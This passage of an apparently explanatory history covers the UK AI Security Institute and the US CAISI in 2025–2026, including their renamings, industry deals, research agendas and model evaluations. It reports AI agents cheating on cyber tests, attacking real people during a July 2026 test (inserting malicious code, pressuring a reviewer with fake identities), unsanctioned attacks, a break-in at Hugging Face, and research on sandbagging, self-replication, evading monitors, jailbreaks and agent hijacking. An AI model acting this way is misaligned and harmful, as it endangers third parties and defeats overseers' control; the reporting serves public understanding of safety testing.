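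A second possible motive was economic growth. In January, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to spread AI through the economy and, as Jackson noted, made little mention of safety. The press release had growth in its title, and Kyle argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. But ministers had used that argument since 2023, and had launched the institute's grants in October 2024 under the title *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Growth explains the way they presented the change better than their choice of the word "security". If growth had been the only aim, they might have preferred the "AI Solutions Institute" that Bhatti proposed in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, which would spread good practice in using AI. She thought the government was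 focusing even more on "narrow AI risk".

The new name may also have been meant to protect the institute. Governments are usually reluctant to cut national security work, and opponents find it harder to portray such work as a brake on innovation. With the promised law delayed, a security role would give later ministers another reason to keep the institute. Loss of control also remained part of its research under the new name, which is consistent with an attempt to protect that work. But the evidence is circumstantial. Labour had kept the institute and planned to strengthen it, so it faced no obvious threat. Later in 2025, Kyle also told the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, to concentrate on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. That suggests a general preference for defence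 work more than a plan to protect one institute.

Kyle said the change was a matter of accuracy. He told ITN that he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", having watched the institute study chemical and biological risks since he took office in July 2024. Ian Hogarth, its chair, agreed that its focus had been on security "from the start". The institute's 2024 publications mostly support them. But Kyle exaggerated when he said he was being honest about this work "for the first time", since the institute had publicly described its chemical, biological and cyber testing a year earlier. The new name also doesn't fit the institute's work on loss of control and societal impacts well, and its later job advert still gave its mission as understanding "the safety of advanced AI systems".

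The new name's accuracy best explains why so much of the testing programme could stay the same. It does not explain the date, because "security" would have described the work just as well in November 2024. The timing and the disclaimers about bias and speech make more sense as messages to Washington and American companies, and much of the language came from the growth agenda. The protective motive may have been real, but it has the least evidence.

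### The agreement with Anthropic

On 13 February, the day before the speech, Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). The government announced the memorandum and the renaming in the same press release. The two sides would explore using Anthropic's models to help people find government information and services online. They also hoped to work together on scientific research, support for startups, and the supply chain for advanced AI. Anthropic would contribute data on how people use its models at work. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and Meyer noted that the announcement mentioned no financial terms.

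Kyle's department and Anthropic also agreed to continue their joint research, through AISI, on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Kyle was therefore responsible for both testing Anthropic's models and persuading the company to help the British economy.

The institute's own publications explain why this could be a problem. The founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". In *Early lessons*, the institute wrote that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". Khlaaf also wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships", though she was writing about defence. Such a conflict could matter even if nobody falsified a result. A minister negotiating with a company could ask the institute to delay an awkward report by a few weeks, or prefer that the testers spend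 their time on something else.

There was no sign of this in February 2025. Three months before the agreement, the institute had published results showing how easily a jailbreak overcame the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model. The day after signing, Kyle told his audience in Munich that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to such attacks, though he named no companies. The government's new Sovereign AI unit ran the partnership, which put some distance between the testers and the deal. The institute had always faced some pressure from developers, because any developer could withdraw access to its models. The memorandum gave the government its own reason to keep Anthropic happy.

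That reason grew stronger when the relationship became more commercial. The memorandum left the government free to buy from Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The department that houses the institute later chose the company to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic said the project built on the memorandum and would begin by helping people find work and training.

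Ministers also wanted similar agreements with other leading AI companies. Deals with all of them would remove the risk of the government favouring Anthropic over its competitors, but would leave the department with a reason to go easy on every major developer its institute tests.

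## What the UK institute tested after its change of name, 2025 to 2026

Peter Kyle said in February 2025 that the institute's work would not change under its new name. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published twelve weeks later, describes the programme team by team, so readers can begin to check his claim against AISI's earlier account of its work. In autumn 2024, AISI had said it was evaluating cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards. It was also doing some research on "foundational safety and societal resilience".

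### The research agenda of May 2025

| Subject | In 2024 | In the agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 47 puzzles for the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 80 automated evaluations, probing by human experts, plans for simulated networks |
| Chemistry and biology | Question sets and written laboratory tasks | Still a priority, as "dual-use science", but without details |
| Criminal misuse | A private set of requests for help with crime | A team of its own |
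| Autonomy and loss of control | Agent tasks | Tests of self-replication, plans for tests of sabotage and evading monitors |
| Safeguards | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, defences for open models, attacks through poisoned training data |
| Alignment | Plans for "safety cases" | Plans to test whether models are misaligned, grants for outside research |
| Effects on society | One societal impacts team | Separate work on human influence and on societal resilience |

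All the main subjects of 2024 survived. Bias, which Kyle had ruled out, does not appear among the agenda's six areas of risk.

The cyber team added a method it called expert probing, in which specialists in hacking and in AI work with a model to find out how little human help it needs to complete a task. Automated tests are quick enough to run before a release, but AISI thought they often missed what a sophisticated attacker could do with a model.

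The criminal misuse team started with a simpler method. Working with other parts of government, it wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to create a large dataset and put them to a range of models. Another language model then marked each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The tests used only single text questions and measured whether a model would help, but not whether its help was any good. According to UKTN, the institute had not yet decided in July 2025 what to do about the risks it found. Kyle had named child sexual abuse as one of the team's subjects in February, but in May AISI still called it an "emerging area" that it was exploring. It published its approach in December. In early 2026, it published a method for measuring how much models help in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

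The plans for studying loss of control were more ambitious. Researchers borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from a disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. They asked which abilities an AI system would need to escape its operators' control, such as obtaining computing power or copying its own weights, and built tests for each. They also planned to test whether models could slip security flaws into a developer's code without human reviewers noticing. None of these scenarios needs a human attacker, although the last resembles what security services call an insider threat.

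The agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, though the institute had used the phrase the year before. The team would track how people and businesses use AI and would look for large-scale risks, including overreliance on AI, unstable markets and economic threats from labour market changes. These subjects are further from security than most of what the institute published in 2024.

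Kyle's claim is therefore fairly accurate about the subjects, but less accurate about scale and methods. Even the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

On 18 December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. It had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

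The testers used question sets with automatic marking, longer written tasks such as planning a laboratory experiment, and agent tasks such as attacking a simulated network. They normally ran each task ten times on each model. A model that succeeded three times scored 0.3 for that task, and its overall result was the average across tasks. To estimate the uncertainty in that average, AISI divided the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, the standard error would be 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.08, or eight percentage points, so a five-point gap between two models would be very little evidence that one was better.

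| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50% |
| Length of cyber task a model can finish half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% worse, 2022 | 60% better |
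| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60% |

The institute used experts' estimates of how long each cyber task would take a person. By that measure, the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months or so. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete any task that normally requires ten years' experience.

In biology, the experts answered 38% of the questions correctly, so a model that did 60% better got about 61%. The institute also measured how much models help non-experts by asking them to write a protocol for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with access to a frontier model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, these odds would imply about 54% in the other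 group, which is 2.7 times the success rate rather than 4.7 times.

The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But the best safeguards had improved. The experts bypassed one model's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. A model released six months later took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. Developers had put particular effort into defending against biological misuse, and safeguards against other harmful requests were often much easier to bypass. More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

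The self-replication results come from 11 tasks that are simpler than their real equivalents. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. It found no model that reasoned about underperforming, though in a few cases a model detected the test and behaved differently. The search could have missed sandbagging that a model never mentioned in writing.

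The trends report has serious limits as public evidence. The institute did not name models or companies, and it withheld the details of its most sensitive tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat those tests or tell which developers had weak safeguards. The capability charts plot the best score to date, so they can only rise or stay level, even if some new models score lower than old ones.

The scores also depend on how hard the testers try. One model's cyber score rose by nearly ten percentage points after two weeks of work on its tools and instructions. The institute often could not fine-tune the models and did not always build special software for them, so it may have underestimated what they could do. But real attacks also involve obstacles that the tests leave out.

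By May 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks to five months. That summer, it found that giving agents more computing power changed both their scores and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. Some of the acceleration may therefore reflect how testers measure models, though results from simulated attacks in 2026 suggest that much of it was real.

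### The Mythos models and an accident in a cyber test

The institute's trends report described a simulated attack with nine stages. Models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely succeeded at the other two, even when testers set each stage separately. In spring 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Soon afterwards, according to the institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. The institute has several simulated networks, so the results may not be directly comparable, but models clearly improved a lot within about five months.

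Better models also made the tests less reliable. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a way around a task may score well without having the skill the task was meant to measure.

A worse incident occurred later that month, while the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, giving the agents access to the open internet and turning off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do at their best. In ten runs, agents took action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure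 the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online. The testers also made mistakes in some of the instructions, which led agents to believe they could not solve the task by the intended route. Those mistakes were only part of the explanation, since some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

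AISI accepted part of the blame for the accident, saying it had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The accident interrupted core security work that had continued through the change of name. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then, it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran.

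The accident also blurred the line between security and safety, because testers who had set out to measure how useful a model would be to a hacker learned how a model might behave without a human hacker involved. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and described the study as an investigation of "alignment failures".

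The government also continued to treat loss of control as part of the institute's job. In early 2026, an MP asked how the science department defined the term. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the institute was researching it. In the institute's report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

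Three days earlier, the institute's directors had written to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

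### The Alignment Project

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In 2024 the institute mostly approached it through safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. After the name change, the institute began funding alignment research on a much larger scale.

The Alignment Project opened with £15 million for outside researchers. Its backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought the total to £27 million. If those projects received all of it, the average grant would be £450,000, but some of the money may be for later rounds.

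In April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, the institute announced 20 grants for research on AI and society. Each was worth up to £200,000, so the total was at most £4 million. The later Alignment Project had almost seven times as much money, although not all of it came from the British government.

A minister who wanted the institute to work only on security would have had little reason to start such a fund, since a misaligned model can cause harm without an attacker. Officials could still justify the fund on security grounds by treating such a model as an insider threat. The accident in July 2026 makes that argument more persuasive, but it happened after the institute awarded the first grants.

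The project also gives companies a role in research that might reveal problems with their products. Amazon Web Services was one of the companies that backed the testing statement at Bletchley. Its involvement in the project does not show that it influenced which research received money, but the institute warned in 2024 about conflicts of interest in choosing which risks to study. The first researchers received their grants less than ten months before December 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

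### Persuasion, elections and emotional support

The institute also ran large studies of ordinary users. In one, published in *Science* in December 2025, participants discussed political issues with a language model. Researchers measured their attitudes before and after the conversation and compared the change with that in a control group. They also gave open models of different sizes the same additional training, so that they could separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

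Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it bigger, and could make a small open model rival a much larger one. Some of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling the model to fill the conversation with facts was one of the most effective methods, but AISI found that it substantially reduced accuracy.

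A second study found less reason for concern. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had researched election topics with a chatbot in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI calculated that this was equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The researchers also ran two randomised trials to see how AI affected political knowledge. People who used AI learned almost exactly as much as people who searched the internet themselves, and both groups believed less misinformation afterwards. The institute acknowledged that other studies had reached different conclusions.

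Kyle had said that the institute's staff would not look into freedom of speech. The two political studies are consistent with that promise, because the researchers did not recommend what anyone should be allowed to say. But they had to decide which claims about political issues were accurate, and a politician worried about bias might object to a government body doing so.

The research on emotional reliance is harder still to connect with security. In a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the British population, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The margin of error for the 33% figure is about two percentage points. Only about 80 respondents were daily users, too few for detailed conclusions about them.

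The researchers also looked at an online forum for users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. The forum had more than two million members, and during one outage they posted more than 30 times as often as usual. Many described anxiety, poor sleep or other signs of withdrawal. People who complain on a forum about an outage are probably more attached to the chatbot than most users, so these posts show that strong dependence exists but not how common it is.

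Although ministers removed bias from the institute's scope, they did not stop it from studying society. Political persuasion could interest a security agency because a hostile government might use it, but loneliness is less obviously a security subject. In February 2026 the institute moved further from security by publishing a pilot study of how much AI improves productivity in common office tasks, which it ran with the government's new Future of Work Unit.

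### Money, staff and access to models

| Year | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Conditional promise to maintain the annual budget until 2030 | Just over 30 technical staff in May | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release |
| 2025 | No new budget with the new name; £15m Alignment Project with partners | No comparable figure | Work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security; new research agreement with Google DeepMind |
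| 2026 | £120m in the Budget package | Roughly 100 employees in May | Agreement with Microsoft; one reported refusal by Anthropic |

Ingham (2026) reports in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that the £120 million for the institute was part of a package for the autumn 2026 Budget. The package also included £165 million for biosecurity and another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury presented the package as a way to spread the benefits of AI, help British AI companies grow and protect the country. Ministers had promoted the renaming with much the same combination of growth and security.

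*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) later put the Budget's new money at £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million covered cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier testing, so most of it was probably for organisations other than the institute. How much the £120 million adds to the institute's annual budget depends on how many years it covers.

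The staffing figures suggest that the institute grew considerably, although they are not fully comparable because the first counts only technical staff and the last counts all employees. In December 2025 the government called the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025). The institute's leadership also changed. Adam Beaumont had been director for a few months when he wrote his review of 2025, and by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running the institute.

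Developers gave the institute deeper access to some models. They let it test versions with the safety filters turned off, which the public cannot do, and sometimes gave it models before release. In its 2025 agenda, the institute also mentioned privileged access to tools for fine-tuning models, but seven months later it wrote that it often lacked such access. Its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, tested the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models internally.

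This access remained voluntary. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model in September 2026, in the weeks after the institute published its report on Mythos 5. The two events may be unconnected, but they illustrate the institute's problem, which is that it needs to publish embarrassing findings about companies that can refuse to give it their next model. Some outside testers also said they were getting far less time to study models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

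### Still no law of its own

By December 2026 the institute still had no statutory basis and described itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Several groups had pressed the government to go further. In 2025 ControlAI, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, proposed making the institute an independent regulator with powers to enforce safety standards. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. A parliamentary committee then asked ministers, in a published letter, whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

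In January 2026, a minister repeated the government's usual position in the House of Lords, that existing regulators would oversee AI and the institute's findings would inform them, according to Westminster Brief. A peer replied by quoting the institute's warning about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Existing regulators mostly deal with particular industries or types of harm, and it is unclear which would be responsible for an unreleased frontier model.

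Burnham strengthened the institute's political position in November but gave it no legal powers. He credited Rishi Sunak with creating it and called it "a global asset". He asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. He also wanted independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and suggested that some might work inside the companies. But the Prime Minister's Office wrote only that he had "asked" companies to be transparent and was offering them the institute's help.

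The institute gained work on standards and a direct role in advising the prime minister, but its authority over developers remained the same as in 2023. In October, ministers tabled a clause on inspecting AI companies. If it becomes law, it could change that authority, particularly if ministers choose the institute to carry out the inspections.

### What shrank and what outsiders cannot see

Bias is the clearest example of a subject the institute dropped. From the renaming until late October 2026, none of AISI's blog posts was mainly about bias or discrimination. The institute had already moved away from the subject in 2024, but Kyle's announcement made that harder to reverse, because a researcher who noticed unfair treatment in a new model would now have to explain why the institute should study it.

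The grants for research on AI and society may also have ended. No second group of awards appears on the blog after April 2025, while the Alignment Project grew. The institute might have continued the work through its own societal resilience team, which began that year.

Its reports on individual models became narrower too. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each covered at least three subjects, while later reports on the institute's blog concentrated on one, usually cyber capabilities or misbehaviour by the model. The institute may have continued to run the other tests and kept the results private, as it had with biology in 2024. The public report on Mythos Preview covers the model's hacking skills but not whether the institute found it useful for making weapons.

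Chemistry and biology are the hardest subjects to follow from outside. The blog had no post mainly about either for 20 months after the renaming, although the trends report included extensive results from the chemistry and biology team in December 2025. Two posts then appeared on 26 October 2026. One was about filtering dangerous material out of the training data for biological models, and the other was about whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions.

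The published staffing totals still do not show whether the crime team took researchers from the work on society. Outsiders also cannot see how much time the institute spent on each subject, how many models it tested before release or how many developers refused.

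## The US institute becomes a center for standards and innovation, January 2025 to March 2026

When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in February 2025, staff at the US institute did not know whether they would still have jobs by the summer. Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI the month before. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, claiming that it imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI, according to The National (2026). The repeal did not close the US institute, but the Commerce Department had created it without legislation and could close it without any.

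### Staff cuts and deleted terms

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced in early February that she was leaving. Axios (2025) reported that her staff had not been invited to the Paris summit, and that the administration planned to fire probationary employees across NIST. The cuts could affect up to 500 of the agency's roughly 3,400 people. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation, which usually lasts a year at American agencies. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, judged the institute "effectively done for". It was unclear whether officials objected to the safety work or had picked the people who were easiest to dismiss.

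These were reports of plans, but NIST did lose staff early that year, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It is unclear how many of those who left worked for the institute.

In early March NIST sent a new cooperation agreement to the institute's research consortium, which had started with about 200 partners. In it, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. In the previous version, NIST had encouraged them to find and correct discrimination by models, for example on grounds of race, gender or age. Trump had signed an order against "ideological bias" in AI on 23 January. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the order was reaching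 government scientists and their partners by April.

The new agreement probably affected the partners more than the government's own testers. Neither of the joint reports that the US institute published with its British counterpart in 2024 had covered bias, but a university group that joined the consortium to study discrimination had lost its official reason to take part. NIST kept "safety" in the consortium's name until May 2026.

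### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing in January. He wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, based on the voluntary standards that had worked in cybersecurity. On 3 June he announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce called this "transforming" the institute, while the Washington AI Network, which hosted a gala where Lutnick spoke that evening, called it "closing" the institute in *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

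At the gala, Lutnick called AI safety "sort of an opinion-based model" and said that Commerce was "the standards department", according to The Georgetown Dish's *Washington Dresses Up for AI*. He wanted companies to go to CAISI voluntarily and customers to be able to find out there whether anyone had checked a model. Most of this had also been the old institute's job.

Lutnick was harsher in his written statement, where he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the old institute had no power to limit anyone, so he was promising to remove restrictions it could not impose, much as Kyle had ruled out work on free speech that his institute was not doing. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory"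 because he also promised that AI systems would meet national security standards.

Conservatives had been making the charge of censorship for months. In March Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, had requested all of the institute's documents from the Biden years that contained words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" or "harmful bias". The request is evidence that the group suspected censorship, but it does not show that any took place.

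Most of the statement is a list of tasks, and many of them were familiar.

| Task in Lutnick's statement | Under the old institute |
|---|---|
| Guidelines on AI security, help with voluntary standards | Yes, it had published draft guidelines |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes, with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Cyber and biology, but no chemical tests in the joint reports |
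| Work with defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Yes, some had helped to test o1 |
| Comparing American and "adversary" AI, tracking the use of foreign AI | New emphasis |
| Looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI | New emphasis |
| Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation, seeking American "dominance" of standards | New |

The word "demonstrable" could have narrowed the testing, because a researcher who wants six months to find out whether a model can copy itself cannot demonstrate that risk at the start. Lutnick did not name loss of control, and he wanted CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. Work on labelling AI-made content also disappeared from the list, though Kelly had made it a priority in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

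Lutnick kept CAISI inside NIST and announced no new money or legal powers. The institute's foreign role changed most. The old institute had led a network of allied testers, while CAISI was also supposed to protect American companies from those allies' regulators.

### Why the administration kept its testers

The wish to undo Biden's work explains why the administration dropped the institute's old name, but not why it kept the office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", so keeping the name AI Safety Institute would have been awkward. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, later welcomed the institute's replacement before a House committee and complained of "political rhetoric" in NIST's work, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

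Congress offered a way to keep the institute. In 2024 the House science committee had approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorized a similar center, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). In February 2025 Jay Obernolte, a Republican on the committee, said he would reintroduce legislation to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Lutnick chose a different name, but keeping the testers and dropping "safety" already had support from both parties.

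Industry also stood to benefit, because the department promised companies a "primary point of contact" in the federal government, which would spare developers from explaining the same model to several agencies. OpenAI's chief executive had welcomed national testing in 2024, when California was considering its own law. But there is little evidence that companies pressed for CAISI in particular. It comes mainly from Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who credited support from "industry groups" without naming any.

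Competition with China was probably the argument that worked best with this administration. Carson had called the planned firings "a gift to China". Lutnick wanted to sell American AI abroad, and in his gala speech he invited allies to invest in data centers that American companies would operate. An office that could show foreign buyers the weaknesses of Chinese models would help sell American ones.

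### Survival or a new purpose

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie writes that Carson saw the announcement as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A month later, Carvao (2025) called it "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". He thought the government was shifting its focus from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

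Carson's reading fits the domestic work, because CAISI had the same parent agency as its predecessor, the same kind of agreements with developers and much the same cyber and biology tests. Carvao's reading fits the foreign tasks, which are too prominent in the statement to be merely symbolic.

The new name may have saved the institute, since observers were writing it off in February and it had a list of new tasks by June. But Lutnick had spoken well of NIST's AI work before anyone reported the firings, so he may have wanted to keep the testers all along. The rebranding certainly made them easier to defend, because few Republicans would campaign against standards or innovation.

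### The AI Action Plan turns the name into tasks

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. Kratsios's office had led the work and received more than 10,000 public comments. CAISI has a role in many of the plan's recommendations. The table draws on the copy of the plan in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the House committee's summary and a report by Cybersecurity Dive.

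| Subject | CAISI's part |
|---|---|
| Chinese frontier models | Study their censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish results "as appropriate" |
| National security risks | Lead evaluations of frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons |
| Foreign AI projects | Help collect and distribute intelligence |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on a technology programme |
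| Evaluation methods | Help write guidance for federal agencies and hold meetings at least twice a year |
| Incidents | Help include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams |
| Data centers | Help write security standards for sensitive government work |

The fourth row shows the return of a subject that Lutnick had left out. The House committee explained "AI control" as ensuring that AI systems remain under human control, which is close to the British institute's research on loss of control. The White House instead justified the work by saying that it wanted to use AI in defence, where officers cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

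The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for companies. It wanted the government to buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". So the administration was asking its own testers to look for political bias in Chinese models while objecting to testers who worried about bias in American ones.

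Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on national security risks but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. CAISI took on more tasks without gaining new powers. It still could not issue regulations, though the law firm Steptoe pointed out that its findings might lead other agencies to regulate.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years and so a small cut after inflation, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The administration had proposed cutting $325 million from NIST as a whole, but the compromise spending bill before the Senate in January 2026 rejected that cut.

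### The first DeepSeek report

CAISI published its first big evaluation under the new name on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

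The largest capability gaps were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. Across 13 benchmarks, GPT-5 mini cost an average of 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance.

The security tests covered two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, a model working on a user's task encounters malicious instructions meant to divert it. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. How serious that difference is depends on the underlying rates, since 12% against 1% would be a much smaller problem than 60% against 5%.

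With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

CAISI's censorship test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

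Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, warning that its measurements had "methodological limitations" and that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model", according to MeriTalk.

### Criticism of the design

Eric Hartford, who makes language models without built-in refusals, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He had a stake in the argument, but in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* he raised several points about the design that deserve an answer.

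Hartford was right that the findings included no backdoor or spyware, although Lutnick had named backdoors in June as something to look for. Hartford also thought the report blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running downloaded weights on a private computer, which does not.

He was wrong that CAISI had left out other open models, because it included gpt-oss, which anyone can download. But one American open model is a small sample, and he reasonably asked why CAISI had not included Meta's Llama or France's Mistral. A determined criminal can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so they matter more to an ordinary business that builds a product on the model and expects it to ignore malicious instructions.

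Hartford also objected to private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot reproduce. But a developer may have trained its model on the questions in a public benchmark. Using both, as CAISI did, is probably the best available compromise.

His most convincing complaint was that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. The censorship test included American models, but only measured how often they repeated Chinese narratives, so a model that repeated Washington's narratives instead would have scored well. The results show that DeepSeek's models lean towards Beijing on these questions, but not which country's models are more politically neutral overall.

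### Kimi K2 Thinking

In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved.

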